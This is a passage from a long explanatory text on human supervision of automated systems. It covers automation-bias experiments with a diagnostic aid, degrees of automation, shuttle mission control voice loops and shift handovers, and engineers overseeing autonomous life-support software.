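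In those trials the help disappeared, which is easier to notice than wrong advice. Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and others at the Berlin Institute of Technology published two experiments in 2008 in which AFIRA worked for a while and then gave a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that 17 of 23 did (74%, given as 75% in later papers).

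In the second experiment, participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had already been checking less on the first nine faults. They had opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

Manzey and colleagues then tested 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three used an aid called AFIRA. For one of these groups, AFIRA only diagnosed faults. For the second, it also listed the actions to take, and for the third, it listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed. After 18 correct diagnoses in two hours, AFIRA gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it identified the same fault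 correctly.

On that fault, people did much better without help. On the other 18, students with an aid got nearly all of them right, while those without one averaged 91%. Over all 19 faults, students were about 98% correct with the aid and 91% without it. The aid was therefore still worth having if all errors matter equally, but they rarely do. In a real cabin, the one fault that the aid gets wrong could easily matter more than the other 18 together.

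In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people with both a wrong diagnosis and a missing one. When AFIRA was right, 89% of repair attempts were correct. That fell to 17% when it was wrong and 66% when it gave no diagnosis. The missing diagnosis always came last, when people had more practice and good reason to be suspicious, which may account for some of the difference. But wrong advice also does more damage than missing advice when separate groups face the two failures. The 17% may be so low partly because many participants couldn't check a diagnosis properly even if they wanted to. They had learned the task from a slide presentation lasting 30 to 40 minutes, whereas the Berlin students trained for hours.

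The evidence mostly suggests that tired people check automation more carefully, although one theory of the vigilance decrement blames tiredness for missed faults. Clegg and colleagues tested some people at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. The early group opened more readings, but the extra checks brought no significant gain in accuracy. In another AutoCAMS experiment, seven of the 16 people who met a wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night after more than 20 hours awake. The tired participants apparently compensated by being more careful, but this slowed their responses on one of the secondary tasks.

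### Not checking, discounting and looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted AFIRA's diagnosis.

Those 11 might have noticed the contradiction and trusted AFIRA anyway, which psychologists call discounting, or they might have looked at the numbers without taking them in. The timing of their clicks favours the second explanation. One would expect somebody who has just seen a number that doesn't fit to slow down. Students who caught the error did, spending longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, but those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

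Pace is indirect evidence, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the most automated version. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already reported the results of this second experiment, so the two papers describe the same data.

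Eleven students followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The flow would have been normal if the diagnosis had been right. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

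Looking without seeing resembles the inattentional blindness of the people who missed the gorilla, but they were concentrating on something else, whereas the students were looking at the number they had decided to check. It happens to professionals too. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which airline pilots looked at the display showing their automation's mode and still got the mode wrong.

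One weakness in the evidence is that a person can see a number and then forget it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, 73 could recall all the readings they had checked, but this does not rule out forgetting as the explanation. These students had just spotted a contradiction, and a surprising reading is easier to remember than one that seemed routine. With only four students in question, looking without seeing is a likely explanation but not an established one.

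These causes need different remedies. If operators skip checks, a control room can make the readings easier to reach or require operators to open them. Those changes would not help operators who open every reading but absorb none of them, and might lead more operators to do this. Discounting seems to be the rarest cause in these experiments, although it is probably what most people imagine when they hear that an operator trusted a computer too much.

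### What practice with failures changes

The researchers told all of these students that AFIRA could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses, but the warning was not enough. Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing failures would work better by having AFIRA miss two of ten faults during training for half of their participants. They told the other half only that failures might occur.

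The training worked for missed alarms. Between faults, participants who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When AFIRA first failed to announce a fault in the main session, 18% of the trained group overlooked it until the cabin was in an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of the group that had only been warned. The next time AFIRA missed a fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the warned group had learned about as much from one miss as the trained group had from its training.

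None of this helped with the wrong diagnosis. The 74% who followed it came almost equally from both groups, even though AFIRA had already missed two faults in the same session. Participants had learned to distrust the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training with false diagnoses had the opposite effect, making people check diagnoses more thoroughly but not watch the system more closely between alarms.

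This is sensible in a way, because a fault in one function of a system is often no evidence about another. But it means that training has to include a failure of each function the operator relies on. If pumps and valves break in a simulator but the diagnostic software is always right, operators would learn a good deal about pumps, but they would also learn to trust the software.

The 88-student experiment tested the effect of an earlier wrong diagnosis, which half of the students encountered at the start of the session. The table shows how many students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

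| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. More surprisingly, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did no worse than those who had seen five. They should have done worse if correct advice steadily wore down people's caution. This gives little support to the idea that complacency reinforces itself, though two hours is a short time for a habit to form.

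An early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust, so a manager who measured trust with a questionnaire would have missed the lasting effect. Their trust in AFIRA dropped sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and had largely recovered after about 20 correct ones. But over the two hours they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not yet seen AFIRA fail.

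Parasuraman and Manzey's review is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students who had already seen AFIRA fail still followed it. But a fall from nine to two after one staged failure is a large improvement. None of these experiments retested participants months later, so how often operators would need a reminder is unknown.

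### Does more automation make failures harder to catch?

The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering data to carrying out actions. An alarm that identifies the faulty valve has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals trouble. The degree rises further if the software also recommends a repair, and further still if it carries out the repair. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree. Automation helps while it works, but the higher its degree, the more harm it does when it fails.

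In pooled results from 18 experiments, higher degrees of automation tended to go with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. On this scale, 1 means that two things always rise together and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

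That second figure reached −0.90 in experiments comparing software that only analyses a situation with software that also chooses what to do. This result is the main evidence for the common advice to leave the choice of action to a person. But it comes from only two experiments, both by the Berlin group using AutoCAMS, so the advice has less support than it appears to.

One of the two was the 56-student experiment, in which everyone worked without AFIRA in the final block. Students whose aid had done the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within limits than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved with practice. All three groups had become faster at diagnosing faults. The first group seems to have lost, or never developed, only the skill that the software had replaced, as Bainbridge would have expected.

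When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, it misled six of the 14 students who got only a diagnosis, seven of the 14 who also got a list of actions, and five of the 14 whose aid did everything. These numbers show no trend, although one could easily go undetected in groups of 14. Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid reported where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both did harm when they were wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more.

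In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied simulated air traffic control conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. When the automation missed a conflict and left it unresolved, people who had been working with a lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those used to a higher degree.

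If a lower degree of automation keeps people alert and a higher degree saves them work, a control room might want both. In another air traffic simulation, 192 participants each had software that highlighted conflicts and near misses for them to deal with, software that resolved conflicts by itself, or both. The automation failed once. When the resolving software failed but the highlighting still worked, people with both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with only the resolving software, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower.

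Many more people missed the conflict when the highlighting failed. If it failed alongside the resolving software, the share who missed the conflict was 15 percentage points higher than with the resolving software alone. Among people who had only the highlighting, the share was 42 points higher. Participants had probably relied on the highlights to choose where to look, so they paid little attention to an aircraft without one.

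That result doesn't fit the tree comparison well, since the lower degree of automation produced the worst failure. The outcome seems to depend on which part of the job the person has stopped doing. People who rely on software to find problems are poorly placed to catch one it misses, even if they still make every decision. As with the readings on the ammonia night, a simple aid can serve as a check on a more automated one only if the two are unlikely to fail together.

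### When it is reasonable not to check

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to much of the research on complacency. They argued that an operator who misses a fault has not necessarily been complacent, because someone with several things to watch should look at a very reliable one only rarely. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. If the best plan is to look at a stream once a minute, the operator will miss five out of six anomalies that last ten seconds.

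The argument follows from models like those of Senders and Wickens. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in these models, people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it.

Suppose that fully checking an automated aid's diagnosis takes 20 seconds and always catches an error, and that a wrong repair adds ten minutes of work. If the aid is wrong once in every 20 diagnoses, skipping the check adds an average of 600 / 20 = 30 seconds per diagnosis, so checking is worthwhile. If the aid is wrong once in 100, skipping adds only six seconds on average, so checking every diagnosis wastes time. An operator who skips the check will eventually follow a wrong diagnosis, even though skipping was the right choice. But if a wrong repair could kill the crew, the 20-second check is worthwhile at almost any error rate.

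Operators seldom know how often an aid fails. One that is wrong once in 20 diagnoses still has about a 40% chance of getting 18 in a row right, as AFIRA did. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100, an operator would have to see about 300 correct diagnoses in a row. The rate may also be much higher for unfamiliar faults than for familiar ones, so a good record on familiar faults is a poor reason to skip checking the diagnosis of an unfamiliar one.

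The Berlin experiments answer only part of the objection. The researchers worked out which readings a complete check required and measured how many of them each person opened, which is much better than inferring complacency from a miss. This shows how far a check fell short of complete, but not whether a complete check was worth the time. On average, students in the 56-person experiment opened 93.5% of the necessary readings. As the session went on, they cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like efficiency than neglect.

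One result from that experiment comes closer to real complacency. On the hardest faults, students whose aid did everything completed fewer of the necessary steps than the other aided groups, mostly because they left out the trial adjustments. AFIRA was equally reliable for all of these groups, so a difference in reliability could not justify less checking. But the students whose aid did everything never had to control the system by hand while they had it, so the adjustments may have taken them more effort. Moray and Inagaki could fairly reply that a check is worth making less often when it takes more effort.

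Looking at readings without taking them in is harder to defend as a sensible way to save time, because a student who does this with every reading still spends the time opening them but gains no protection.

To demonstrate complacency convincingly, researchers would need an experiment in which participants know how often the aid fails and how much they lose by each error and each check. Researchers could then calculate the best rate of checking and see whether people check less often than that over many diagnoses. They could also raise the failure rate partway through, tell the participants, and see whether checking rises as much as it should. Outside the laboratory, the most useful evidence would be a record of what operators checked on ordinary days. An accident investigation starts from one missed fault, which Moray and Inagaki's ideal operator might also have missed.

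## How do mission controllers divide the watching among a team?

NASA uses teams because one person's attention is limited. During the space shuttle programme, which ended in 2011, a team at the Johnson Space Center in Houston watched each flight around the clock, and each member was responsible for only part of the spacecraft.

*Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) describes how shuttle controllers divided the work. The flight director made the final decisions and had to weigh the mission's goals against the risks to each system. About sixteen flight controllers sat in the same "front room", each in charge of one area, such as electrical power or the payload. Each also had specialists in a separate "back room". The mechanical systems controller, for example, had two people for the mechanical systems themselves and others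 for the astronauts' cameras, escape hatch and tools.

The back-room specialists had more detailed data than the front-room controller. In *Voice Loops as Cooperative Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, an earlier paper from the same project, Watts, Woods and colleagues report that the mechanical controller's screens updated once a second, while the back room also had paper charts that updated much more often. A specialist could therefore spot a slight trend that the front-room controller would miss.

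The weakness of dividing a spacecraft by system is that faults spread from one system to another. One controller might look after a heater while another looks after the line that powers it. Controllers could open each other's displays, but they had no cue for when this was worth doing, so they relied on what they heard.

### How voice loops work

Shuttle controllers listened through headsets to voice loops, which are shared audio channels, and picked them from a map on a touch screen. They could set many loops to "monitor" but only one at a time to "talk", and they pressed a button or foot pedal to speak. They could save their usual selection of loops. When the situation changed, they switched loops on or off and adjusted the volume of each, so that the most important conversation was the loudest.

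Each controller normally followed at least four loops.

| Loop | Who spoke | Who listened | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight director | The flight director and the front-room controllers | All controllers | Important events, briefly, with a recommendation |
| Air-to-ground | The astronauts and one controller, called CAPCOM | Nearly everyone | Instructions to the crew and the crew's reports |
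| Front-to-back | One front-room controller and their specialists | Mainly that team | Readings and possible explanations, in detail |
| Conference | Controllers whose systems were linked | The same controllers | Nothing, until a problem involved several systems |

Controllers listened to at least four voice loops, because dropping any of the four would put them out of touch with the flight director, the crew, their own specialists or the controllers of related systems. They had many more to choose from, as the 1996 shuttle mission STS-76 used 164 loops.

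CAPCOM sat next to the flight director, but the two mostly talked over the flight director's voice loop so that everyone else could hear.

A controller started a conversation by naming the person they wanted and then their own position. For example, the mechanical systems controller (MMACS) called the flight director by saying "Flight, MMACS". The other person replied "Go ahead" or "Standby". Before calling a colleague, controllers often listened to that colleague's front-to-back loop to find out how busy they were. In a crisis, a controller could interrupt everyone by calling "Break! Break!" on the flight director's loop, but this was rare.

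Controllers could monitor four conversations at once because the loops were seldom all busy together and they didn't try to follow every word. Multiple resource theory does predict that several streams of speech will interfere with each other. Patterson and colleagues cite a study of aircraft carriers, whose experienced crews used their radio channels in a similar way, paying little attention until they heard something they didn't expect. A good system of this kind supports what Woods calls preattentive reference, the ability to judge whether a signal deserves an interruption while paying it little attention.

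### Finding an electrical fault by listening

In one simulation, the mechanical systems controller saw her data change abruptly. She listened to the air-to-ground loop for signs that the astronauts had noticed something odd, and to the flight director's loop to learn whether other controllers had strange data too. She used a conference loop to warn the controller of a related system that her own system was behaving abnormally. Meanwhile, she went through the data with her specialists on the front-to-back loop.

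Then she heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that an electrical bus had failed, which explained her data. She called the electrical controller on a conference loop to ask whether the bus could be fixed, and discussed the consequences with her specialists.

She could have found the failed bus on the electrical displays, but only if she had already suspected a loss of power and could interpret another controller's readings. Over the loop, she got the electrical controller's conclusion instead of raw data. This helps a lot when a controller has to combine mixed streams of information, because a colleague has already done part of the work. But if the electrical controller had been wrong, she might well have adopted the mistake, much as people followed AFIRA's wrong diagnoses.

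### The hydraulic leak on STS-76

As STS-76 climbed towards orbit, a specialist in the mechanical back room noticed that the amount of hydraulic fluid was falling and told the front-room controller. They agreed it was a leak, estimated the rate separately, then compared their figures and settled on 0.3% to 0.6% a minute. Separate estimates protect against arithmetic errors but not against a faulty sensor, since both people were using the same telemetry.

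The mechanical controller then reported the leak on the flight director's loop. The controllers knew that a leak of 1% a minute would mean abandoning the ascent, so they could also tell from the report that the launch could continue. The controller responsible for the booster engines had a routine update to give at about the same time but waited for a pause.

Many of the other controllers immediately started listening to the mechanical team's front-to-back loop. The mechanical controller at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, and soon every controller had to estimate how a shorter mission would affect their own system. Those who had been listening had already had time to think about it. Patterson and colleagues don't say how much time this saved. The time saved would matter most in the first minutes of a problem, when the flight director needs answers from many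 people at once.

Listening in also means fewer interruptions for the people dealing with the fault. The flight director could follow the diagnosis on the front-to-back loop without asking for a report, and other controllers could learn the details without calling separately. As a problem spreads and escalates, the loops get busier, and controllers can take the extra talk as a sign of serious trouble.

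Other diagnoses take days, and one person watching the whole spacecraft could not spend that long on a single part. On an earlier mission, STS-62, the pressure in a fuel pump rose and fell more than it should have, and five attempts to correct it gave puzzling results. Over several days, the mechanical team, other controllers and the engineers who had designed the equipment came up with 19 possible explanations. They concluded that water in a fuel line had frozen and thawed, which hardly affected the mission. One of the other explanations was a fuel leak that would have started a fire on the way home.

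### What observation cannot settle

Patterson and colleagues observed controllers for more than 130 hours, during parts of four missions and 27 simulations, and interviewed them in quiet periods. This is good evidence of how controllers used the loops, and it is fairly clear that they valued them. Some controllers who weren't assigned to STS-76 chose to follow its launch by listening to the loops in an empty room instead of watching from the observation deck, because they learned more that way.

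But nobody compared teams with and without voice loops, so the study can't show how many anomalies controllers would have missed without them. In the simulation, someone without a loop might still have telephoned the mechanical controller about the failed bus a minute later. The researchers also didn't measure whether listening distracted controllers, for example by making them overlook readings while they followed a conversation. And controllers in simulations expect faults, as the pilots in the cockpit studies came to do.

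Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could give some teams the usual loops and others only their own front-to-back loop and a telephone, run them all through a set of simulated failures, and compare how many faults each group missed and how long diagnosis took.

Voice loops don't guarantee that a team will recognise a danger. Watts-Perotti and Woods (2009), in *Cooperative Advocacy*, compare the response to the leak on STS-76 with the last flight of the shuttle Columbia, in 2003. On STS-76, groups with different perspectives checked each other's reasoning. On Columbia, debris struck the shuttle during launch, and managers treated this as a side issue. The groups looking into it didn't cross-check each other, and their work was fragmented. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Houston had voice loops on both flights, but hearing colleagues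 is only a first step towards challenging their conclusions, as the groups on Columbia needed to do.

### Handing over to the next shift

A team that watches around the clock also has to pass on what it knows several times a day. *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson and Woods) examines 16 handovers during STS-76. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) gives more detail on the same handovers, which involved five people from the mechanical team, and compares them with practice at nuclear plants, a railway control centre and an ambulance dispatch centre.

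The two shifts overlapped by an hour. Incoming controllers read the recent log entries, glanced at the displays and listened to the loops before asking the outgoing controller anything. The conversation typically took about ten minutes. Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998) describes about five minutes of intense exchange, with open questions such as "What's going on?" The incoming controllers then briefed the new flight director on the loop, where the outgoing shift could hear them and correct any misunderstanding.

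These conversations could be short because the incoming controllers already knew a lot, and many had checked on their systems while off duty. A handover also brings in someone who hasn't spent the past several hours believing a particular explanation. Of the 75 questions that incoming controllers asked, eight tested whether the outgoing controller might be wrong, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

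Patterson and Woods found that controllers who missed updates could be unprepared. A controller who hasn't heard about an earlier event may misjudge the state of a system, fail to see what is coming next, drop a job the previous shift had promised to finish, or change a plan for no good reason. On STS-76, one outgoing controller passed on the view that, during the return to Earth, the crew should switch off the power unit with the hydraulic leak to avoid relying on a faulty system. If someone had reopened that question overnight, an incoming controller who knew only about the leak would have had no argument ready.

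Incoming controllers never repeated the information back to confirm it, although astronauts did this with commands on the air-to-ground loop. Outgoing controllers also didn't follow a fixed order of topics. Either habit might have caught omissions, but the researchers recorded what people did without measuring how well it worked.

In *Passing the Baton*, Parke, Hobbs and Kanki tested handover methods in a controlled experiment. Fifty people, in groups of five, replaced "corroded" nuts and washers on eight large bolts. Nobody could finish in a ten-minute shift, so each person had to leave half-done work for the next. An average of 6.2 bolts ended up wrong when people left only written notes, compared with 3.5 when they also briefed the next person face to face.

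Written notes did no better than no handover message at all, which left 4.8 bolts wrong. Notes may still be useful, because an error counted only if somebody had worked on the bolt, so people without notes may have made fewer errors partly by getting less done. They could also learn something from how the previous person had left the parts on the bench.

Adding an audio or video recording to the notes worked almost as well as a conversation, with 4.0 and 3.6 bolts wrong, respectively. Parke and colleagues therefore suspect that a briefing helps mainly through tone and gesture, and less through the chance to ask questions. With only ten groups, they could have missed a moderate benefit from questions. Working on bolts is also much simpler than controlling a spacecraft, where an incoming controller may need to challenge a diagnosis.

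The same paper cites a finding that a quarter of errors in American air traffic control happened within 15 minutes of a handover. If controllers changed places every hour, chance alone would put a quarter of errors in that window, so the figure is evidence of a problem only to the extent that they stay at their positions for longer.

### Bringing in an expert who was not watching

Managers of many control rooms would like to keep fewer people on duty in quiet periods and call in experts when something goes wrong. Software can notify an engineer within seconds, but the engineer then has to find out what has been happening.

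Briefing an on-call expert is much harder than an ordinary handover. A controller coming on shift probably worked the day before and has an hour to catch up. An on-call expert arrives in the middle of a problem, may know nothing about the past few days, and has to be briefed by people who are busy dealing with the problem. Each extra person who needs a briefing adds to the team's work before reducing it.

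For some shuttle positions, NASA briefed on-call experts in advance. Two people were on call each day, for 12 hours each, and both had to receive a 15-minute update every day even if nothing had happened. These updates took half an hour of experts' time a day, instead of the 24 hours needed to staff a console. But an on-call expert isn't watching, so somebody else has to notice the fault and decide to call.

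How much briefing an on-call person needs depends on how much history the problem has. An extra robotaxi agent called in during a power cut could probably start answering questions about dark traffic lights within minutes, because each question has little history. The puzzling fuel pump on STS-62 had days of history, and an expert who didn't know that history might have suggested a test the team had already tried.

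### Two operators sharing a fleet

In Houston, many people shared the work of watching one spacecraft. A team supervising a fleet of robots could instead give each operator certain robots or certain tasks, or let everyone control everything. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo let pairs of operators decide for themselves how to divide the work.

The study's 48 participants worked either alone or in pairs to clear simulated explosives. Some had six robots for finding bombs inside buildings. The rest had those six plus eight outdoor robots that found mines and needed less steering. Each pair shared one map and typed messages in a chat window, and either member could command any robot.

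Adding a second operator improved the results but did not double them. With only the bomb-finding robots, one operator found an average of 5 bombs in 20 minutes, and a pair found about 7. In the larger task, one operator found 28 mines and a pair found 30.5, a gain of 9%. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the task, which had only five buildings to search. Once a pair had cleared the obvious mines near the entrances, the rest were hard to find.

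The second operator made a bigger difference to workload. In the larger task, people in pairs rated their mental activity 36% lower than people working alone did, and felt 27% less time pressure. Each also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. A control room needs operators with time to spare when several robots get into trouble at once. Measures of routine output don't include this benefit, so a second operator looks like a poor investment to a company that considers only output on a normal day.

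In many pairs, one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs, much as controllers in Houston concentrate on their own systems. Pairs that specialised more in mines found more of them (a correlation of 0.89). That figure probably overstates the benefit of specialising, because the researchers measured specialisation by how many more mine-clearing robots one partner ran than the other. A pair that hardly used those robots would score low on specialisation and also find few mines. Specialisation in bombs did not correlate with the number of bombs found.

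### Teams that run ships from shore

Teams also divide their attention in a newer setting, the shore centres that monitor or control ships at sea. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reviews 51 publications on how these teams, and comparable ones in submarines, nuclear plants and aviation, build a shared understanding. Josten's main conclusion is that a team's situation awareness depends on what its members know, what they pass on to each other and how the others use it.

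The layout of a room can change how much a team talks. In one line of research, submarine control-room teams talked less and completed more tasks after moving from a traditional layout to an inward-facing circle. So a busy voice channel isn't necessarily a sign of good teamwork. People also talk more when there is a fault, such as a hydraulic leak. Josten does not count frequent communication, on its own, as evidence that a team understands its situation.

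Another study in the review found that groups controlled a changing system better than individuals did, and that most of the advantage may come from combining several people's estimates. If that holds in control rooms, a team could get much of the benefit with little extra work by having two people judge a reading separately before they discuss it, as the mechanical team did with the leak.

The review is little help with practical questions such as how many ships a team of three can supervise. Many of the situation awareness studies relied on freeze probes, which miss how a team's understanding changes from minute to minute. Josten selected and coded the publications alone, discussing doubtful cases with colleagues. Of the 65 reports sought from the databases, Josten could not obtain 16.

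### The space station and Artemis

NASA still divides the work in much the same way. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues report that more than 80 experts in 22 console disciplines are ready to respond when something goes wrong on the International Space Station. The station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019, of which 18, or about one a year, were faults in its own systems that needed urgent diagnosis. So many experts stand ready for such rare faults because nobody knows in advance which discipline the next one will need.

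Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026 according to NASA's *I Am Artemis*, sent four astronauts around the moon in the Orion spacecraft. In Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* (2026), a reporter who watched the team rehearse describes about 20 controllers updating the flight director by headset. A large wall screen listed every reading that differed from the flight plan's predictions, so every controller could see anomalies outside their own area.

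A Mission Evaluation Room with 24 consoles supported the controllers. NASA usually staffed each console with two engineers, some of them from the companies that built Orion. According to *NASA debuts new Orion mission control room for Artemis 2 astronaut flight*, the controllers flew the spacecraft while the engineers compared its data with its expected performance and diagnosed problems. This resembles the shuttle's front and back rooms, since the engineers could concentrate on a puzzling reading while the controllers continued the flight.

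The team had to work fast at least once. Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, reports that a warning of a possible cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Astronaut Victor Glover later said that getting the warning five minutes later could have changed everything.

### When Earth is 20 minutes away

On a mission to Mars, a radio signal may take up to 20 minutes to travel each way. With that delay, if the same warning came 15 minutes before a burn, controllers in Houston would learn of it five minutes after the burn was due to start. Their advice would reach the crew 20 minutes later.

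The 20-minute delay each way makes voice loops nearly useless for urgent work between Earth and the spacecraft, because someone who called and waited for "Go ahead" would wait 40 minutes. Controllers could still listen to the crew, but they would hear about events 20 minutes late. Within Houston, the loops would work as before.

The crew would therefore have to do the urgent watching and diagnosis themselves. Four astronauts would each have to cover five or six of the station's 22 disciplines, even with everyone awake. McTigue and colleagues point out that astronauts often can't see the data that controllers use, and that their training encourages them to follow instructions from the ground exactly. A Mars crew would need access to those data, a deeper understanding of how the systems affect one another, refresher training on board and help with troubleshooting.

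McTigue and colleagues doubt that artificial intelligence could replace the ground team's combined console experience of more than 600 years. They made that judgement before today's AI models existed, so it is weak evidence of how much of the diagnosis could now be left to software. Their more lasting point is that the crew must be able to understand what the software is doing and why, because nobody in Houston could step in quickly if it was wrong.

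Houston would still be useful for slower problems. A 40-minute delay would hardly have mattered to the engineers who spent days on the STS-62 fuel pump. But briefings would have to change. In the bolt experiment, people receiving a face-to-face handover asked an average of 3.7 questions, which would take almost two and a half hours if they had to wait for each answer before asking the next question. Recorded messages worked nearly as well as conversation in that experiment, so a crew and its ground team could probably exchange long spoken briefings and try to answer the likely questions in advance.

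The response to the 2015 ammonia alarm would have divided naturally along these lines. The software and the crew handled the urgent part themselves, and they could have done so just as quickly on the way to Mars if the ship had a second compartment to retreat to. Controllers on Earth could have done the hours of checking that followed.

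## How did engineers supervise life support run by software?

When a crew is too far away for Houston to help quickly, it needs life support that can run for long periods with little human attention. Engineers at the Johnson Space Center began building control software for this in 1995 and tested it on the ground for months at a time. The software ran by itself most of the time, and the engineers supervising it eventually did other jobs as well.

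In the autumn of 1997, four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. Wheat in another chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and physical and chemical equipment regenerated oxygen for the other three. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) describes the software that moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the people, the plants, several storage tanks and an incinerator for the crew's solid waste.

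### Three tiers of control

The designers called the software 3T because it had three tiers, which ran at the same time but at different speeds. The speeds in this table come from *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, 2005).

| Tier | Time scale | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A few minutes | Schedules tasks and shares out resources such as oxygen |
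| Sequencer | 30 seconds | Turns each task into steps and picks procedures to suit the conditions |
| Skills | 1 second | Operate individual pumps and valves, and read the sensors |

For part of the test, the incinerator ran every four days. Burning the waste required oxygen, so for about a day before each burn the software stored the oxygen from the wheat instead of sending it to the crew. When the time came, the planner changed the target gas levels in the airlock and passed the task to the sequencer. The sequencer broke the task into steps that kept the airlock's oxygen at the right concentration, and the skills carried out each step on the hardware. Sensor readings went back up through the tiers, so the sequencer could check that each step had worked and the planner could check the whole task. The carbon dioxide from the incinerator went to the wheat.

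If a step failed, the sequencer could try a different procedure or, as a last resort, put the equipment into a safe state. The planner could then make a new plan. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery (2003), in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, call this principle "cognizant failure", meaning that each tier should detect and report its own failures.

In the code for a later system that recycled water, the sequencer first checked whether a valve was already in the right position. If not, a skill sent the command to turn it, and the software waited, up to a time limit, for the valve's position signals to confirm the change. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such confirmation for their relief valve.

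This kind of check depends on the quality of the sensors. For one part of the water system, the team chose pumps that did not report their speed, because one alternative could not work at the required pressure and another cost too much. The software had to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump was running. One pressure sensor served eight tubes, so the software and anyone supervising it needed three to five minutes to learn of a failure.

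### Fewer hours at the console

In earlier tests, engineers watched and adjusted the equipment from a console in two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The gas-transfer software, which ran from 6 October to 19 December 1997, typically needed six to eight hours of their time a week. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space*, report that engineers spent those hours calibrating sensors and archiving data. Each incineration took another six hours, and each planting and harvest took another three.

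Including the extra work, a week with incinerations required about 18 hours, a sixth of the earlier figure. A week without incinerations required less than a tenth of the earlier figure.

The comparison is with earlier tests rather than with the same equipment under manual control, so other differences may account for some of the saving. It also covers only one console. The gas-transfer software sounded its alarms in the control room, and Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues mention in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that ground controllers supported the crew around the clock, so other staff were probably there to hear an alarm when nobody was at the gas console. On Mars, the crew would have to respond themselves. Even with ground support, the four people in the chamber already spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repairs.

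### Checking from an office

The water-recovery test, which ran from 2001 to 2002, went further by letting engineers supervise from their offices. Volunteers supplied urine and water from showers and hand washing. Microbes removed organic matter and ammonia, membranes removed salts, a heated wick recovered water from the leftover brine, and a last stage purified the water to drinking standard. The software managed more than 200 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves).

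Over 12 months, the software ran 98.75% of the time and was down for a total of about four and a half days. Each week one engineer, known as the Prime, checked the equipment and the software from a computer three or four times a day, including weekends. The Prime was also on call to go to the laboratory.

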